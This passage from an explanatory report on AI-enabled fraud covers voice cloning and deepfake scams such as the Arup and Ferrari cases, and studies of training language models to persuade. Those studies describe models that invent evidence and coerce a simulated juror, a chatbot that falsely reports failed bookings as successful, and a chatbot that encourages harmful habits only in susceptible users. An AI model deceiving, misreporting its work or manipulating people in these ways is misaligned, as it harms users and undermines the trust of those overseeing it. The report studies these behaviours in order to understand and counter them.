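The number of targets each worker handles would show how far this has gone better than the number of compounds, which can fall for other reasons. In November 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported that syndicates were moving from large compounds to apartments, hotels and rented offices. Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026) attributes the move to pressure from law enforcement. Smaller sites would suit a syndicate that needs fewer people, but a syndicate could also spread the same number of workers over more buildings.

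Automation would not necessarily free the people in the compounds. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, told Ang that criminal networks would use their trafficking routes for other purposes. Li fears that governments will lose interest in scam centres once fewer of their own citizens are trapped inside, and that police will find fewer informants. Researchers would lose sources too, because most of the insiders who described the compounds to Gressel and colleagues were survivors of trafficking.

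## Impersonation with cloned voices and faces

A fraudster who poses as a company's director has to imitate a real person, perhaps in front of someone who knows them, whereas a romance scammer can invent a person and use almost any pleasant voice and face. The impersonator can use a voice clone or a deepfake, which is synthetic audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In experiments, short clips of cloned speech fool many listeners who do not know the speaker. In the documented corporate frauds, the fakes supported a pretext that fraudsters were already using by email.

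### How a voice clone works

A typical voice-cloning system has two main parts. The first is a neural network that turns a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train this network on recordings of many people until recordings of the same person produce similar embeddings and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. The embedding therefore describes the speaker's voice and contains little information about the words.

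Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1. They multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per voice, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used embeddings of 192 numbers to find the most similar-sounding stranger for each of 220 speakers, and these closest matches scored 0.6 on average.

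The second part is a speech generator, which takes a text and an embedding and produces sound. It is trained on recordings of many speakers and learns how the embedding changes the way a sentence sounds. It can then produce speech in a new voice from that voice's embedding. The recording can be short because the generator has already learned to produce speech and uses the recording only to match the voice. Jessica Barker of the security firm Cygenta says 12 seconds of audio is enough, or even five, according to *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026). But a few seconds from a conference speech contain little about how the speaker laughs, hesitates or talks to a colleague, so the generator fills in those habits from other people's speech.

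### Live calls and face-swaps

A conversation is harder to fake than a voicemail. In a fully automated call, one program transcribes what the target says, a language model writes an answer and a voice generator speaks it. If these steps take 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 seconds, the target waits 1.1 seconds, whereas people usually reply after about 0.2 seconds. Developers shorten the delay by starting the speech before the answer is complete, or by using one model that takes in and produces sound directly. The system also has to detect whether a target who pauses has finished or is looking for a word. If it gets this wrong, it interrupts or leaves an awkward silence.

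Alternatively, the fraudster can speak himself while software makes his voice sound like that of the target's boss. He then handles the timing and the awkward questions, but much of his own rhythm and word choice remains. He can also hold only one conversation at a time, so he loses the scale that makes AI attractive for phishing.

Face-swapping starts from video of an actor rather than text. In every frame, the software finds the actor's face, works out its angle and expression, and draws the other person's face in the same position. At 25 frames per second, it has 40 milliseconds to do this. The actor supplies the hair, body and gestures, and a separate system has to produce the voice and keep it in time with the lips. When the actor turns sideways or a hand covers part of the face, the software has less of the face to track. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator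 in June 2024, repeats police advice to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head and to watch for anything abnormal.

A fraudster can avoid the time pressure by making the video in advance, but then it can't respond to anything the target says.

### Does it sound human?

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic voices reading the openings of scam calls. Its four scripts covered bank, tax, lottery and prize fraud. Two stock AI voices and two American men read them, once calmly and once urgently, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two Americans then labelled each clip as AI, human or uncertain.

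The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, with "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but somebody who chose "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and guessed on the rest would also average 37.5%. A better measure compares how often listeners called the AI clips AI with how often they called the human clips AI. By that measure, their ability to tell the two apart was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

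Listeners took hesitations and filler words as signs of a real person, although the researchers had written the same "uhs" and "ums" into every script. These scripted fillers may also have made the two men who read the human clips sound artificial, since few people can read out an "um" naturally. One stilted reader could have affected half of the human clips. Participants who had taken security training did about as badly as the rest.

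Barrington and colleagues ran a larger test, with 300 listeners and clones made by the company ElevenLabs from two short clips per speaker. Listeners recognised 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real. Both rates were better than guessing but below the 70–80% accuracy in earlier studies of less advanced clones. Longer clips were easier to judge. Practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without making their answers more accurate.

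This level of accuracy would be little use in an office. Suppose an accounts department receives 10,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. At the rates Barrington and colleagues measured, staff would suspect 61 of the fakes and about 3,230 of the genuine callers, so fewer than 2% of the calls they suspected would be fake. They might also miss more fakes than the volunteers did, because nobody would have told them to listen for AI.

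### Does it sound like this person?

A caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud department only needs to sound human, because the target has never heard that employee before. A caller posing as the target's own director also has to sound like the director. Tang and Groh (2026) point out in *VIPBench* that a cloned voice can be indistinguishable from a real recording and still not sound like the right person.

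Barrington and colleagues, and Tang and Groh, both played listeners two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Barrington and colleagues used 304 new listeners for this test and did not tell them that some voices might be AI-generated. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 answers from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American celebrities, and made the clones with a newer commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person".

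| What the listeners heard | ElevenLabs clones, median listener | Cartesia clones, average of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The newer test was harder, so its 59% doesn't mean that clones have become worse. Tang and Groh took each celebrity's recordings from different interviews and podcasts, where microphones, moods and topics vary, and listeners often failed to match even the real voices. When both clips came from the same real recording, 91% of answers were "same person". Clones should therefore be compared with genuine clips from a different recording, and they scored only 10 percentage points lower than those. In both studies, clones scored roughly four-fifths of the way from a different person to the real one.

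Clones varied widely around this average. For 26% of the clone pairs in Tang and Groh's test, most listeners said the two clips came from different people, and for another 16% listeners were evenly split. A fraudster who needs to imitate one particular director may therefore end up with an unconvincing clone.

Barrington and colleagues' results also show that a cloned voice can be mistaken for a particular person's without sounding fully human. Listeners asked to look for AI caught about three in five clones, but the median listener asked only about identity accepted five in six as the person being imitated. Someone who expects a call from their boss is closer to the second group, and may blame a slightly metallic tone on a bad line.

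Most listeners in these tests did not know the speakers. In Tang and Groh's test, listeners failed to identify the celebrity in 78% of trials. According to another listening study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone who knows the speaker well, because people have strong memories of their friends' and partners' voices. A pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), gives this some support. Participants responded faster to familiar voices and gave them lower similarity scores than strangers' voices. Hanne, who hears her director every day, is probably harder to fool than an employee who has met a distant executive twice.

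These experiments used short recordings and did not ask participants for anything a fraudster would want. Bhatti and colleagues cite a live test of ViKing, a system that combines a language model with synthetic speech to make phone calls, in which participants gave up sensitive information at substantial rates. The test did not measure how genuine the voice seemed, and participants may have disclosed information despite doubting it, since Bhatti and colleagues also cite research in which people complied with scam calls despite saying they were suspicious.

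### The Arup fraud

In the best-known corporate case, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a written message in mid-January 2024 from someone posing as the company's UK-based chief financial officer. The sender asked for help with a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee had doubts but joined a video conference, where he saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. According to the law firm Stewarts, he discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters.

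According to the Hong Kong Government's later account, police concluded that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the finance chief, and that the employee and the fraudsters did not interact during the meeting. The fake executive gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message. This differs from the common retelling, in which the employee talked to a room full of deepfakes. The case is therefore evidence that a recording can deceive someone, but not that AI could hold a convincing video conversation in 2024.

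The video could not answer questions, but the finance chief's authority made up for this, because a one-sided meeting seems less strange between a senior executive and a subordinate than it would between friends. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, a police cybercrime officer explains that subordinates generally do not interrupt their supervisors, and that fraudsters claim to be busy so that nobody has time to ask questions.

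Arup has confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters used fake voices and images without breaking into its systems. Other details are less certain. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that police first said everyone in the meeting except the targeted employee was fake, but The Standard reported that the fraudsters had told other real employees to attend. The Standard also mentions one-to-one video calls with staff, though it is unclear whether these were recordings. The investigation was still open in late 2025, with nothing new about the attackers, according to University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

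The fake video probably made a difference in this case, because China Daily (2024) reports that the employee's suspicions about the message faded once he saw the finance chief and his colleagues. This account depends on the recollection of a victim, who would naturally stress how convincing the video was. Even so, of the cases described here, this is the only one with direct evidence that a deepfake changed the target's mind.

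Fraudsters used the same method on a trading company in Hong Kong in May 2024. An employee received a WhatsApp message from a supposed finance chief in Britain, joined a nearly 30-minute video conference and transferred almost HK$4 million. Police believe this video, too, consisted of altered public footage.

### The attempt on Ferrari

*Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes how a Ferrari executive received unexpected messages about a big acquisition in July 2024. The messages seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In a phone call that followed, the caller said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates.

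A Ferrari executive was already suspicious of a caller posing as the company's CEO, Benedetto Vigna, when he noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* describes how the executive apologised, said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

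The caller, unlike the video at Arup, had to respond to his target, so he faced a question that no public recording could help him answer. The executive also knew Vigna well enough to discuss books with him, which may have made him better at hearing that something was wrong. It is hard to tell how much the cloned voice helped or hurt the fraud. It may have kept the executive on the line longer than a stranger's voice would have, but its flaws deepened his suspicion.

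The story comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, and Ferrari declined to comment, so the use of a voice clone is unconfirmed. In a similar failed attempt two months earlier, fraudsters imitated Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising group WPP, on a Teams call, according to The Star's *Ferrari narrowly dodges deepfake scam simulating deal-hungry CEO* (2024).

### The alleged $129 million scheme

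The largest case so far is still an allegation. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men of helping to steal more than $129 million from companies around the world. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the men allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and that victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain between June and September 2026. When prosecutors announced the charges, extradition was pending and no court had tested the evidence.

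*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes the alleged method. An employee authorized to make large payments received a message from a supposed chief executive about a confidential deal, sometimes through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign. A phone or video call followed, with an AI-generated voice and in some cases an AI-generated face. The employee then had to consult another impostor, who posed as a lawyer from a well-known firm and gave the instructions that led to the transfer.

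In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a payment of $2.85 million in this way. The firm's operations department stopped the payment, and did not have to judge anyone's voice to do so. Edelson's account of the incident mentions a written message and a fake lawyer, so the employee may never have heard or seen a synthetic chief executive.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what news reports call AI. The alleged methods do not suggest anything beyond human ability. The business email compromise described in the 2020 paper on cyberpsychology also involved an executive, a secret deal and an outside lawyer, and the attackers carried it out by email.

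The $129 million therefore doesn't measure how much AI added. To estimate that, we would need to know how many employees would have paid after the message and the lawyer's call alone. For example, if 4 of every 100 employees who receive the message would pay with an ordinary impostor on the phone, and 7 pay when the caller has the boss's voice, the clone accounts for 3 of the 7 payments. Nobody has published such a comparison for a real fraud.

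Part of the effect may come simply from making a call. Page cites a 2026 report by the telecommunications company Verizon in which attacks combining fake text messages with voice calls succeeded 40% more often than traditional email phishing. That figure includes calls by people using their own voices. Ordinary business email compromise also remains very profitable. The $129 million taken worldwide over more than a year and a half equals about 4% of the losses Americans reported from such fraud in 2025 alone.

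### How common the attempts are

A 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner is the usual source for the claim that deepfake calls have become routine. It found that 41% of chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's digital security, had seen an incident in the previous year. News reports disagree on what counted as an incident. Page describes incidents involving a deepfake, while Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, describes social engineering attempts that involved a phone call to an employee. Kobie adds that 36% had seen attempts by video call and 79% had seen email phishing or business email compromise.

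The 41% is a share of security chiefs, not of calls or frauds. A company counts if it received one call in a year, even if the attempt failed. If each person at a firm of 1,000 independently had a 1 in 1,900 chance of receiving such a call during the year, the firm would have a 41% chance of receiving at least one. Deepfake calls could therefore be very rare for any individual employee.

Security chiefs also have to decide which incidents involved deepfakes, often from an employee's description of an unrecorded call. Since listeners in the experiments mistook about a third or more of real voices for AI, some reported deepfakes were probably people doing impressions or just claiming to be the boss, which would inflate the count. Successful fakes that nobody noticed would lower it, and there is no way to tell from the survey which error is larger.

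Police figures have the opposite weakness, because they include only what victims report. In his 2024 question, the Hong Kong legislator cited a study that had found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year. But the police, who had kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023, had recorded only three cases: Arup, the trading company and a gang that used face-swapping to apply for online loans. Two years later, Barker's impression was that attackers used cloned voices more often than video, which they saved for specific, valuable targets.

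## How training can make a model manipulate or deceive

Nearly all the AI systems described so far were ordinary commercial models following instructions. Instructions alone can produce a good deal of manipulation. The share of Gemini 3 Pro's replies that used a manipulative technique more than tripled when it was told to manipulate people. Sometimes giving a model a goal is enough to produce such behavior. Wei and colleagues cite Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. In that test, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, used misaligned tactics (ones its developers would not want) to get better prices from suppliers.

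A fraudster could deliberately train a model to deceive. A company that only wants more sales, agreement or engagement could accidentally train its model to manipulate customers by rewarding it for those results, because a false statement sometimes earns a higher score than a true one.

### How developers train a persuader

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce similar ones. To train a model to persuade, they could use conversations in which people changed their minds. The model learns to imitate the whole conversation, including the parts that had no effect on the person's view.

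A reward model is a second model that predicts how high a reply will score. Developers train it on past conversations whose results they know. They can then use it without changing the persuader, by having the persuader draft a dozen replies and sending the one the reward model scores highest. The benefit depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the true effects of the drafts follow a bell curve, picking the best of 12 with perfect predictions gains about 1.6 standard deviations on average over a random pick. If the predictions correlate with the true effects at only 0.2, the average gain is about 0.3 standard deviations.

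In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model being trained to persuade attempts the same task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and the software adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely in future. If four attempts receive 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the model becomes more likely to write as it did in the last two. If the best attempt included an invented witness, the model also becomes more likely to invent witnesses. Over many rounds, it can learn tactics that nobody showed it.

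### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured persuasion the same way as in the later contests with human debaters. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

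| Change | Added effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
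| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its post-training did. Larger open models were more persuasive when the researchers had post-trained them identically, but there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which their developers had each post-trained differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which were probably much larger.

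The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, so the complete system was neither small nor independent of a commercial developer.

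Personalisation made little difference to how persuasive the model was, whether it received only the listener's own explanation of their view or also their age, politics and education. Personal details may matter more in phishing, where they make the sender seem credible.

Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Using the reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The share was 12.5 points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not measurably increase persuasion.

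False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, models that made more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one large model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test of lying because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that persuasive models made many claims and were less accurate as a side effect, which fits the later contests with human experts.

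The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions also made far more inaccurate claims. They shifted people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with an average of about one inaccurate claim per conversation across all combinations.

### A courtroom game that rewards only belief

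Political claims can be hard to check, so in October 2026 Wei and colleagues used a setting where made-up claims are easier to spot. They took 1,221 criminal trials from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror who could not see the list. The prosecutor sent three messages, and after each one the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty.

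The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with this reward:

r = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The beliefs are the juror's probabilities of guilt, and the format score encourages the model to lay out its answer correctly. If the juror starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.8, and the format score is 1, the reward is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. The prosecutor gets the same reward whether it persuades the juror with real testimony or an invented confession, because the formula doesn't take truth into account. The written instructions told the prosecutor to be honest, but it got no reward for following them.

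The models played a prosecutor trying to persuade a stubborn juror who started out 10% sure of guilt. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the juror's belief by 49 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, leaving the juror about 96% sure on average. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. Qwen3-4B invented something in nearly every game after training against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games after training against a neutral one.

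In one case, about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. The trial was held no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed. The model also told the juror that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%. Wei and colleagues call this belief coercion, because the speaker dictates the conclusion instead of arguing for it.

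After training, the models also made up substantially more in games they had not been trained on, in which they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

The researchers analysed 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies, adjusting for the strength of each case and the instructions the model received. Misrepresentation, false information and belief coercion were among the strategies most closely associated with a high final belief, but so were some honest ones, such as logical argument. These correlations do not prove that the inventions convinced the juror, but they suggest that honest tactics could also have earned high rewards and that the training favoured whichever successful tactics the model found most easily.

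### Lies and mistakes

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model can recognise it as unsupported, and hallucination if the model takes it to be real. To tell the two apart, they collected invented claims from different points in training and asked the models whether each was a fact about the case. They asked once outside the game and once in the middle of the prosecutor's argument.

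The models recognised some invented claims as false and accepted others as true, so both explanations play a part. Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than early ones, which suggests that the inventions had become more blatant. Yet training also made the models worse at recognising any given invention. A model can therefore start by making false claims because they work, and gradually lose the ability to tell that they are false. This could help a fraudster, because a model with safety training may refuse to tell a lie it recognises.

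The models accepted more inventions as true when they played the prosecutor. The researchers take this as a sign that pressure increases hallucination. But a prosecutor also has a reason to vouch for its own evidence when the court asks about it, so some of those answers could be further lies. The answers given outside the game are better evidence of which inventions the models could recognise.

### Which remedies worked

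The researchers first told the models which strategies they could use and which were forbidden. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning on honest games played by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reductions to 45% and 16%. Neither remedy lasted once training rewarded belief alone. The models soon went back to the forbidden strategies, sometimes after correctly noting in their written reasoning that these were not allowed.

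Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden strategy that a judging model found in a game. After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut forbidden strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. The reductions were 72% and 61% when the penalty was combined with the honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini.

The honest models were less persuasive. With the penalty alone, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by only about a quarter. Without the penalty, training increased the shift by three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger. Combining the penalty with the honest examples raised the increase to 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. A company that cares about honesty might accept weaker persuasion, but a fraudster has no reason to.

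The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it applied once per kind of strategy, however often the model used it. For example, a prosecutor received the same penalty for inventing six witnesses as for inventing one.

The researchers also trained the models to spot fabrications. The models became almost perfectly accurate at this, but they used forbidden strategies about as often as before. Learning to recognise lies does not remove a model's incentive to lie if lying still earns a reward.

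The same model served as juror, assigned the penalties and measured the improvement, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to write in ways it did not flag. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, including some from penalised models. This makes evasion less likely to explain most of the improvement, but 30 games are too few to rule out subtler forms of evasion.

### Misleading with true statements

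A model forbidden to make things up could still mislead people with carefully chosen facts. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. In an example by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and he reports every result truthfully. Half of the 60 implicated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the investigation works. With full information, she would convict only the 30 guilty defendants.

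Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to train Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, by reinforcement learning. The model tried to shift another model's opinion on a seven-point scale over three rounds. Training raised its average gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points with the listener used in training. Its gain also rose with two other listeners, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 and from 0.80 to 0.87, so it had not just learned one model's weaknesses.

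Much larger models did better without any such training. With the first listener, GPT-4o gained 0.62 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1 1.27. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. Someone who wants a persuasive system and can access a leading model therefore has little reason to train a tiny one.

### Manipulation as a by-product of pleasing customers

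Companies have commercial reasons to train models to increase sales or customer satisfaction. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of such training. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred, while instructing it to remain truthful.

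The trained models usually won more of the audience and misled it more often, but the headline percentages make the change look bigger than it was. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from one model whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of sales pitches. In one of the five comparisons, disinformation fell after training, from 7.8% to 5.5% of the other model's social media posts.

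Even a small rise matters to a company that sends millions of messages. The invented claims can also look harmless. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model praised the case's soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found more extreme behaviour when they rewarded a chatbot for the equivalent of a thumbs up from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit and approved when the chatbot encouraged it, so the chatbot learned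 to encourage such habits.

Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible and gave the chatbot some background on each person. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the others sound advice.

The model learned to do this because its reward depended on users' approval. Imagine 100 users, of whom 98 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that always encourages gets two. To get all 100, it has to tell the two groups apart. In the Nigerian prince scam, a fraudster chose the story that singles out susceptible people, or at least benefits from it, whereas this model learned to find them without anyone asking it to.

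This kind of targeting is hard to detect. A tester who poses as an ordinary user sees only good behaviour, and the trained models showed little or no change on standard tests for flattery and abusive language. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the models scored better on these tests but still gave harmful encouragement.

Using another model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data sometimes made the manipulation subtler. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. That reply contains no false statement, so a filter is less likely to flag it and a customer is less likely to object to it.

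### Simulated listeners and small models

In most of these experiments, models played both the listeners and the users who gave the thumbs up. People may be harder to fool, or vulnerable to different tactics. A human juror would probably have questioned a surveillance video in a trial from before the First World War. Wei and colleagues had also told the juror that the evidence a prosecutor reveals is always true, which made inventing evidence unusually effective. A fraudster's target gets no such assurance, although Hanne at the furniture importer might trust a message from her supplier about as much.

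Studies with real people found similar but smaller effects. In the political experiments, the reward model made human listeners somewhat easier to persuade while slightly reducing accuracy. When El and Zou asked people to choose between sales pitches written before and after training, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This shows that some of what the model learned also worked on people, but not that they preferred the false parts. Williams and colleagues also cite another team's study, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing real raters that wrong answers were right.

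The trained models were small as well. The researchers found similar patterns when they repeated their main tests on somewhat larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the courtroom game and 27 billion in the chatbot experiments. Leading commercial models are much larger and go through more safety training, which might prevent the problem. But a more capable model could also find better ways to earn the reward. The political experiments do not show which would happen. A reward model brought a smaller gain to commercial models there, but it only chose among their drafts and did not change the models themselves.

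Together, the experiments are good evidence that rewarding persuasion without rewarding honesty tends to produce dishonest persuasion. Because none of them involved training a model to obtain payments from real people, they don't reliably show how large the effect would be in a leading model that talks to people about their own money.

### Do criminals train their own models?

The best evidence on this comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The researchers collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from underground cybercrime forums, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. They later added discussions up to July 2026. Most users who had adopted AI used mainstream products. The researchers judge that essentially nobody in this underground has the money, equipment or knowledge to develop a leading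 model.

Sellers on the forums advertised "Dark AI" services, often claiming to have retrained a model on criminal material. Many users asked for free access, but the researchers found very little discussion of whether the services were useful.

The best-known of these services, WormGPT, appeared in 2023. CyberScoop reported that its makers claimed to have trained it on phishing templates and malware data. OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) records that later products with the same name were built on Grok and Mixtral, two existing models. Nobody has publicly identified the model behind another version, WormGPT 4.

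Security companies describe a similar market. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around services that sell ways to bypass the safeguards of commercial models, "rather than genuine independent models". Rapid7 describes some criminal services as little more than overpriced public models, though it found others useful. Both companies sell protection and have a reason to exaggerate the threat, so their agreement on this point is more convincing.

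The forums do not represent all criminals. Hughes and colleagues did not study organised crime groups or governments, and a scam syndicate that trained a model for its own use would have no reason to advertise it. The technical barrier is also not very high. Retraining an existing model is much easier than building one, and low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model by training a small set of additional numbers, runs on consumer hardware. Offenders who produce child sexual abuse material already use it to adapt models and remove their restrictions.

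A stronger reason to doubt that many fraudsters train their own persuaders is that they gain little from it. In the political experiments, a reward model trained for the purpose on tens of thousands of conversations added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models. Moving from one version of GPT-4o to the next added 3.5 points, with no training by the user.

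## Digital security: break-ins that begin with a deceived person or AI agent

Instead of asking victims for money, criminals who use existing models can deceive an employee into letting them into the employer's computer systems, then use that access to steal or extort.

Suppose the fraudster who wrote to Hanne, the clerk at the furniture importer, wants the firm's files instead of a payment. He could send her to a copy of the firm's login page and collect the password she types. He could call the IT help desk, pose as a colleague who has lost his phone, and persuade the technician to reset the colleague's password. Or he could get Hanne to install a fake update that lets him control her computer remotely. Such a program, known as a remote-access trojan, is especially useful because Hanne is already logged in to the systems she uses.

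A clerk's account rarely gives access to the whole firm, so the intruder looks for one with more access. He reads Hanne's mail to learn who runs the systems, searches shared folders for passwords, and writes to colleagues from her real address. Security staff call this lateral movement. Once he controls an administrator's account, he can copy the customer records or encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom.

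### How often breaches begin with deception

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Attackers first got in through software flaws in 31% of cases, phishing in 16%, stolen login details in 13% and pretexting (deception with an invented story, often by telephone) in 6%. Phishing and pretexting therefore started about a fifth of the breaches. The share that began with deception is probably higher, because some of the stolen login details may have come from earlier phishing.

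Page's 40% figure for attacks combining fake text messages with voice calls comes from the same report, but Verizon was measuring phishing simulations, the exercises companies run on their own staff. The median success rate in these simulations was 40% higher for campaigns by voice or text message than for campaigns by email. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), had already attributed the higher success rate to criminals rather than to simulations.

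Keepnet (2026), a security company that supplied some of the data, gives the underlying rates as 2% and 1.4%, a difference of six clicks per 1,000 people. That difference matters little to an intruder who needs just one victim. If 200 employees each have an independent 1.4% chance of falling for an email, the chance that at least one does is 94%, compared with 98% if each has a 2% chance. The voice and text results come from only 35 campaigns.

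### A fake meeting at a cryptocurrency firm

*UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a break-in at a financial technology company, which Google's security firm Mandiant investigated. UNC1069 is Mandiant's name for a profit-seeking group that it links to North Korea with high confidence.

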